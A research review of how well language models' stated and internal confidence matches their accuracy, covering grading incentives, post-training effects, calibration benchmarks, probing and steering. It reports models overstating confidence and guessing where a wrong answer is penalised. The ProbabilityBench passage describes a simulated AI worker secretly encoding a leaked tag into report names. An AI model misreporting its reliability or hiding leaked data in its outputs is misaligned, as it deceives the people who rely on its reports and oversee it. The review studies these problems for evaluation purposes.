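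Later work has been less favorable to stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2024 research that found that it tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty. Stated percentages also did poorly in the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues. The 2023 result covers short factual questions and a handful of models, and the alternative that stated confidence beat was often very poor. The result supports asking for a number when nothing better is available, but it does not show that stated confidence is generally well calibrated.

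### Grading that rewards guessing

An assistant could also decline to answer when it is uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models discourages this. They define hallucinations as plausible false statements.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves some errors even if the training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one at a time. They proved, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Ideally, post-training would teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases.

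Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

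p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer when the penalty is 3, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, and abstain when the penalty is 9, because it would lose 1 point on average. Testing a model at several thresholds shows whether it acts on a sensible level of confidence, even if it never states one.

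In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, which for GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about the headline score would reject it. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, because the prompt had stated the penalties.

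Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and because the grading still favors a guess when a search fails. They also don't expect much from adding more tests for hallucination, because models can still do well on most of the prominent benchmarks by guessing.

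A harder objection is that users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model might learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty and keep guessing when it does not. The 2026 article accepts that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but argues that the right penalty varies with the situation. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A hidden penalty would therefore be arbitrary, while stating the penalty makes the best behavior clear. Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

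The argument about incentives is convincing, but how much of the miscalibration it explains is less clear. The experiment changed how finished models were prompted and scored, not how they were trained. A model that always guesses could still have perfectly calibrated token probabilities, or write "20%" next to its guess. The grading is a good explanation for why assistants say "I don't know" too rarely. The reward calculation at the start of this section explains inflated token probabilities more directly.

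Kalai and colleagues argue that a good assistant should be poorly calibrated in the sense that its output departs from the distribution of its training text. A base model that has no information about someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and nearly every date it produces is wrong. An assistant does better by moving probability from those dates to "I don't know", even though text prediction would favor the dates. This argument does not justify the separate problem of a model being right only 75% of the time when its confidence is 95%.

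### Does newer post-training still do this?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training a model into an assistant harms its calibration, at least when the training is based on preferences or rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared assistants with their base models in over 650 experiments across four model families. Unlike the base models, many of the assistants were miscalibrated even when they answered directly, typically by being overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, as expected from the difference in their training objectives.

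*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it further with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO, using the same data each time. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but didn't correct the confidence itself. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples of self-evaluation, so the improvement in calibration may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

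*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that rewarding answers a program had confirmed as correct raised models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence on mathematics benchmarks. The models were already poorly calibrated, with ECE above 0.3 before the training. But reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward is based on the model's confidence, as *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) found on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

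Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. These models were fine-tuned mainly with supervised learning, so this result also fits the explanation.

Post-training can also change what confidence depends on. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to rewording of the same question. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Neither the wording of the question nor the source of the answer makes a given answer more likely to be right, so a single temperature applied to all prompts cannot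 correct these errors.

Much of the calibration lost in post-training can be recovered on familiar kinds of question. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusted assistants' confidence using a base model as a reference, without labeled answers. This cut ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It also cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, using a much smaller base model from another company. Outsiders generally cannot run the base versions of closed models, so they can measure how overconfident such an assistant is but not how much of that overconfidence post-training caused.

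## How well calibrated are the confidence figures that current models state?

On one difficult set of questions in 2026, the best models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of about seven percentage points. Some other models from the same companies would have scored as well or better by stating the same confidence every time. Neither of the two 2026 benchmarks described below covers the newest models, which are presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

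### Fifteen models on 200 questions

The broader test of stated confidence comes from ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the researchers keep private so that models do not meet them in training. There are 50 questions of each type:

- Spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
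- Calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Requests for a particular word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- "Unknowable" questions, such as the color of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026.

Each model answered every question three times. It had to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the letter was correct. The prompt defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options, and it included a sample reply with a probability of 75.

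The main measure was the Brier score. The researchers use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). For comparison, the "constant" column below gives the score each model would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | ECE |
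|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
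| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

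Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 baseline. That baseline is harder to beat than it seems, because the score's uncertainty term is 0.1875 at 25% accuracy but 0.220 at 67%. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the baseline with a score of 0.191, but this was better than the 0.220 it would have got by always stating 67% confidence, so its stated confidence carried some information.

A fairer test is to compare each model with a baseline that states the same confidence every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched this baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55% every time.

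ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. They give first place to Claude Opus 4.6, although the two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. ECE also favors Opus 4.6, but the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. A version of ECE that smooths over the bins separates them more clearly, at 0.059 for Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini. The clearest evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge comes from lower in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini's ECE was twice as large.

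Small differences near the top of the ranking probably mean little. All three runs used the same 200 questions, so the variation between them does not show how much a new set of questions would change the order. The two leading models beat the human tester by only 0.002. That tester was a single volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

Newer Claude models did better than older ones, with Opus improving from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three releases. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst despite being among the newest models. GPT-5 scored worse at low reasoning effort than at its standard or high setting.

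On the unknowable questions, which nobody can answer from general knowledge, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but chose the right option more often than that. This is probably because some options were more plausible than others, such as a common color for a kiosk.

Refusals make some of the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across the models, most refusals were on the book questions, usually because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875. That is a larger penalty than a typical GPT-5 Nano answer received, but much smaller than the penalty for a confident mistake.

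### Prompt wording and favorite numbers

The prompt in this test told models which number to use for a random guess, which may have encouraged them to state 25% on the unknowable questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect how the prompt is framed. They used only one prompt, so they could not measure how much another wording would change the ranking. Researchers have no standard prompt for eliciting stated confidence, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

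Some models also state certain numbers more often than others. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range. Dai and Wang found that three values made up most of the responses from the models they tested.

Rounding alone raises the Brier score, where lower is better, only slightly. Stating p when an answer's true chance of being right is q raises the expected score by (p − q)². Rounding a true chance of 0.87 to 0.90 adds only 0.0009, and rounding to the nearest ten percentage points never adds more than 0.0025. The increase is much larger when a model states the same number for very different answers. If it states 95% for an answer with a 55% chance of being right, the expected score rises by 0.16. The stated confidence also fails to rank that answer below one that really is 95% likely to be right.

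### Estimating a chance in the world

A stated percentage can describe either the model's own reliability or a chance in the world. If a model answers "Jupiter" to the planet question and states 70%, the figure is an estimate of the model's own reliability, because the answer is fixed. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic because more knowledge would reduce it, so a model with more knowledge should state a higher figure.

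Suppose a model reads a short memo about a company and estimates the chance that the company will default on its debts within a year. If the memo leaves out the company's cash reserves, even an ideal reader can't be certain. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric. The best estimate is the same for every model with the same information.

The probability of a yes-or-no event converts easily into confidence in an answer, since a 12% chance of default means 88% confidence in "no default". But estimating a default rate requires weighing evidence about companies, while judging one's own answers requires knowing where one tends to go wrong. Because these skills differ, good results on one are only weak evidence about the other.

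*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of how likely events are. Researchers can see whether a real company defaulted but not how likely it was to default, so the team built three simulated worlds whose rules they knew exactly. These covered peer review, company defaults and leaks of secrets by an AI worker. The team turned each case into a short memo that left out some of the relevant facts.

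The leak world shows how they obtained exact probabilities. An AI worker files reports under names that contain 16 random letters. Half the time, it secretly writes a one-letter tag into a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo reveals that the tag is one of m letters, and the letter in the relevant position is among them. If the worker leaked the tag, this match was certain. If it did not, the letter was random and the chance of a match was m/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

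0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × m/26) = 26 / (26 + m).

With eight possible letters, this is 0.765. If the letter in that position is not among the possible tags, the probability is zero. The memo does not explain where the tag would be, so a model has to infer the rule from examples.

The prompt for the ordinary language models asked for the probability of a named outcome, such as default. It told them not to give their confidence in whichever answer they chose, because a model that put the chance of default at 12% might otherwise reply 88%.

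Dai and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra logarithmic loss expected from using a forecast instead of the true probability. A forecast that matches the true probability scores 0. For one credit memo with a true default probability of 12.3%, a forecast of 20% would score about 0.02 and a forecast of 50% about 0.32.

One study compared eight ordinary language models with eight "decision models", which return a probability directly. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes. Of the three settings tested, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average error in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. The decision models were generally cheaper, and they accounted for 10 of the 14 cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

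More examples did not always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced the error of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised the error of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Ignoring the memos and always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would give an error of about 0.36, calculated from the benchmark's published probabilities, so Luna did worse than this baseline when given 50 examples. Both models improved with examples in credit risk, so Luna's failure to learn from them was not general.

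The choice of measure matters here too, because logarithmic loss penalizes false certainty very heavily. If a model states 0 for an event that can happen, the KL divergence is infinite. Dai and colleagues therefore treated forecasts below 0.001 as 0.001 and those above 0.999 as 0.999. Under this rule, stating 0 when the true chance is 10% gives a divergence of about 0.37. With a lower limit of 0.0001, the divergence would be about 0.60. The same mistake would add only 0.01 to the Brier score.

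### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by experts. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam ranks models by accuracy, but Scale AI also calculates calibration error from their stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight than they have in ECE.

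Early results on Humanity's Last Exam showed very poor calibration. BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark* gives a calibration error of 89% for GPT-4o and more than 70% for reasoning models. A model that always states 92% confidence but gets 3% of answers right, for example, has an error of 89 percentage points.

However, the way the organizers selected questions exaggerates the problem. They screened submissions against leading models of the time and favored questions those models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. If the organizers keep only the 30 it missed, its accuracy on those is zero and its calibration error is 70 percentage points.

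The early scores show that models failed to recognize how hard these particular questions were, but they are a poor guide to calibration on expert questions in general. The distortion should be smaller for later models, which were not used to select the questions, but it will not disappear if they make many of the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

### What developers publish and what they ask for

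Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their own models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports all gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for calibration in its sections on safety, health or alignment, and the only subheading in its hallucinations section is on cases flagged by users.

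Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that, in a biology exercise, the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model tended to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work was. This finding concerns scientific judgment and does not compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

Developers nevertheless ask their models to express uncertainty well. In its constitution for Claude, a public statement of how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of honesty, including not guessing when confidence is low.

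The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, can produce the same order. If "confident" means 90% and "hedged" means 60%, the four answers score 0.01, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.81. A refusal in the 15-model test scored 0.1875 on average, between the two hedged answers.

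These documents set no numerical target, so we can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model meets their aim. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 are reasonably close to it, at least on those 200 questions. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which is usually safer than overconfidence but is still a calibration error.

Most users don't ask for a percentage in ordinary conversation, so well-calibrated figures may not help them much. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model could make these mistakes even if it would have stated a suitably low confidence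 when asked.

In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* proposed that every benchmark result should include a calibration score, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in the method. There is a strong practical case for this, because calculating calibration requires only a confidence figure and a judgment of whether each answer is right. Researchers can ask the model for the figure, and most benchmarks for multiple choice, short answers, mathematics and code already provide the judgment. Researchers would also benefit from the scores, because they often rely on a model's confidence when they use the model to grade answers or select training data. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, because there is no agreed way to decide whether a whole response is correct.

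Developers might optimize whichever score the leaderboards publish. If that score were ECE, a model could do well by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Publishing the Brier score alongside accuracy would make this easy to spot, because readers could compare the model's Brier score with the one it would get by doing this.

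## Does the stated figure reflect what the model registers internally?

A model may report 95% confidence in an answer with a 55% chance of being right because its internal computation does not distinguish that answer from more reliable ones. In that case, changing the prompt that asks for its confidence will not help. Its internal state may instead contain a sign of the likely error that the stated figure does not reflect. Developers could then improve the figure without giving the model new information about the subject.

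Stated confidence agrees poorly with other measures of confidence taken from the same model. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. The Qwen models tested by Ghosh and colleagues stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but chose to pass on 27% of those questions when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

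A weak correlation between a model's stated confidence and the confidence estimated by sampling its answers does not show which one is wrong. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling on some short factual questions. Determining which signal is wrong requires examining the model's internals.

### Two directions in the activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a sign of error is present inside the model but isn't reflected in its stated confidence. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. As these models process text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Miao and Ungar's probes multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.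 The weights define the direction in which changing the activations raises the prediction fastest.

The first probe predicted the model's accuracy on each question, measured as the share of right answers in 50 attempts. It used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and the prompt did not mention confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions. Another probe predicted the percentage the model stated when it was asked only to estimate its chance of solving a problem, not to solve it. That probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the stated percentages.

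Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the two probes in Qwen2.5-7B stayed below 0.04 at every layer, and 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Moving the activations along the accuracy direction would therefore barely change the predicted stated confidence.

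That figure alone is weak evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, and many sets of weights can predict the same quantity about equally well. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated predictions if the activations they read tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with several directions for each quantity. After they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The two sets of directions still overlapped a little, with a strongest correlation of 0.40 at one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers.

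The relation also depended on the prompt. Using directions computed from average activations, Miao and Ungar found a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when they prompted the model only to rate its confidence. When they prompted it to solve the problem as well, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they had the model give its rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, so the change appears before the model has written any reasoning.

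### Steering the figure

A direction in the model's activations can predict stated confidence without affecting it. Miao and Ungar tested for an effect with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text. To build the direction, they asked the same questions under 11 instructions, some of which told the model to be extremely cautious. They then subtracted the average activations for low stated figures from the average for high ones.

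On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering. Llama's ranged from 18% to 86% and Qwen's from 29% to 93%. The effect was sometimes smaller. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's average moved only from 53% to 64%. Directions taken from base models also worked on the corresponding assistants. Negative steering lowered the Qwen assistant's average from 88% to 39%, so this part of the mechanism survives post-training.

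The researchers then used both directions to correct the stated confidence for each question. Suppose the accuracy probe, after adjustment on separate questions, estimates that Qwen has a 40% chance of solving a MATH problem. Qwen's average stated confidence is 49% at a steering strength of −0.25 and 36% at −0.50, so a strength of about −0.42 should bring it to 40%. The researchers sample Qwen's stated confidence 50 times at that strength and use the average as the corrected figure. Qwen attempts the problem itself in separate runs without steering.

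These are the ECE figures on MATH. SteerConf is an earlier method that asks a model for its confidence using a range of cautious and confident prompts, then combines the replies.

| Model | Token probability | Stated | SteerConf | Stated, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

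The paper reports a four- to sevenfold gain over unsteered stated confidence, but these figures show a gain of about threefold for Qwen, fourfold for Llama and elevenfold for Mistral. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions also fell, from 20–40 percentage points to 9–12.

Steering adds no information about accuracy, though, because it only makes the model state the probe's estimate. A developer could report that estimate directly, but the published comparison doesn't include that option. Miao and Ungar also report results for the correction only on MATH, so its performance under distribution shift is unknown.

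Steering was less dependable in another study. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) steered models of up to 70 billion parameters along directions that represent ambiguity in the input, but this improved calibration only sporadically. Fine-tuning guided by the same directions worked better.

### What a probe can prove

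A successful probe proves that the activations contain information about accuracy, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Miao and Ungar write that the model "knows" when it is likely wrong, but their probe learned to connect activations with accuracy from answers the researchers had graded, and the model itself may not make that connection.

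The information may also come from the question and reflect little self-assessment. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier based only on which words the question contained. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe was no better than the classifier at the layer where it first became useful, though probes at later layers did better. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also reads the activations before the model answers, so it may partly detect that the problem belongs to a hard type.

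Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that probes of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B could read whether an answer was right at several positions in the text, including some where steering did not change the stated confidence. Steering did change it at the line break immediately after the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a question with low stated confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

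The model processes that line break before it reaches the request for a confidence figure, so it seems to assess its answer automatically and use that assessment later. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The stated figure therefore reflects something internal, though not necessarily the answer's chance of being right.

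### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026) proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mainly reflects whether a model will stand by its answer. Eight models first answered questions and stated their confidence, with no mention of a later choice. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

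Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. This could happen even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains below some confidence threshold will make choices that closely follow its confidence. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, using the four models that answered without a chain of thought. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49).

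Probes gave a similar result in Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, they predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Stated confidence and token probability together predicted correctness about as well as the probes did, so on these factual multiple-choice questions the probes found little extra evidence of error that the model could have reported.

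This is hard to reconcile with Miao and Ungar's conclusion that poor stated confidence is a failure to report and "not a knowledge deficit". The results may differ because the questions do. A mathematics problem often looks hard before anyone tries it, while a model has less warning that it has an obscure fact wrong. Miao and Ungar also used much smaller models, which stated their confidence before attempting the problem. Both kinds of failure probably occur, in proportions that depend on the task.

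### Faithful wording

In ordinary conversation, confidence usually appears as wording such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call an answer faithful if its wording matches the model's own consistency. For each claim in an answer, they compare two numbers between 0 and 1:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

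Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on the answer's wording. Consistency is the share of newly sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. If 14 of 20 new answers to the planet question agree with "Jupiter", consistency is 0.70. "It's Jupiter" then has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.70. "It's probably Jupiter" has a faithfulness of 1 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%.

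Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models and averaged faithfulness so that every level of consistency counted equally. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they almost never hedged. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to consistency. Even 0.70 is poor, since a model that worded every answer as a 50% chance would score 0.75.

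Faithful wording can still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers "Saturn" to the planet question every time and writes "It's definitely Saturn". The answer is wrong, but its faithfulness is 1. If the model is just as consistent and certain on 100 questions and gets 60 right, its faithfulness is still 1, but its ECE is 0.40. If it instead gave 60% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be 0, but its faithfulness would drop to 0.60 because its answers would still be the same each time.

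Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness as a goal by describing a model that has learned conspiracy theories from its training text. If the model produces a false claim consistently, hedging that claim would misrepresent the model's own state. But someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs calibrated confidence, and faithful wording helps them only if consistent answers tend to be right.

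### Long reasoning

Gani, Meskin and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (ICML, 2026) that this way of measuring consistency fails on long chains of thought. If a reasoning model answers again from the start, it may reason differently, leaving no matching step to compare. The text often has no clear boundaries between steps, the steps differ in importance, and each one depends on those before it.

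Their solution is to keep the reasoning up to a given step, sample ten continuations, and count how many are consistent with the step the model originally wrote. They do this for up to 20 steps in each chain of thought. They also estimate internal confidence from token probabilities alone, and from token probabilities combined with activations.

The three estimates often disagreed. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, they averaged 0.70, 0.61 and 0.82 respectively, while accuracy was 11%. Across models and tasks, the decisiveness of the wording had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with the one from sampled continuations. Gani and colleagues put the token-probability estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping it at 1, so the size of its gap from decisiveness depends partly on that choice.

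Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 made its wording less faithful to its internal confidence. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence as estimated from activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness measured against that estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The fine-tuned model wrote more hesitations and self-corrections without becoming less confident internally, so a reader would be wrong to take them as signs of doubt.

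Prompts that had made other models' wording more faithful barely changed average faithfulness in reasoning models, although they improved accuracy. Training may be more effective. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models when the confidence stated in each sentence matched the models' own consistency. They added a separate reward for confidence that matched accuracy, because training for faithfulness alone can make calibration worse. Training on a single dataset improved faithfulness across ten tasks.

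## Why does calibration weaken when questions become harder or less familiar?

When questions get harder or less familiar, accuracy usually falls further than confidence does. A model's confidence depends on cues such as how common the topic is or how readily the model produces an answer. Each cue is associated with a certain success rate on the questions used to train or check the model, but that rate may be lower on other questions, and the model has no direct way to detect the difference.

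Suppose the model from the 100-answer example answers 100 harder questions. It again gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, but only 30 of the 60 and 14 of the 40 are right.

| | Original questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.9 | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy at 0.6 | 60% | 35% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.57 |

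The new ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.34. AUROC barely changes because accuracy fell by 25 points in both groups, so the answers given at 0.9 confidence are still more often correct than the others. Correcting 0.9 to 0.75 brought ECE to zero on the original questions, but would leave it at 0.25 on these.

Answers given with higher confidence remain more likely to be correct only if the shift affects accuracy about equally at each confidence level. If accuracy had fallen to 30% for answers given with 0.9 confidence and 35% for those given with 0.6, AUROC would be below 0.5, as TinyLlama's was on TruthfulQA.

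In practice, a model's confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than its accuracy does. For example, a model might be well calibrated on questions it gets 75% right, but its confidence might change only half as much as its accuracy on easier or harder ones. It would then state 85% confidence on questions it gets 95% right, making it underconfident by 10 points, and 55% on questions it gets 35% right, making it overconfident by 20. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that people also overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

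Calibration weakens on harder questions partly because difficulty is hard to judge from the question. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked their success.

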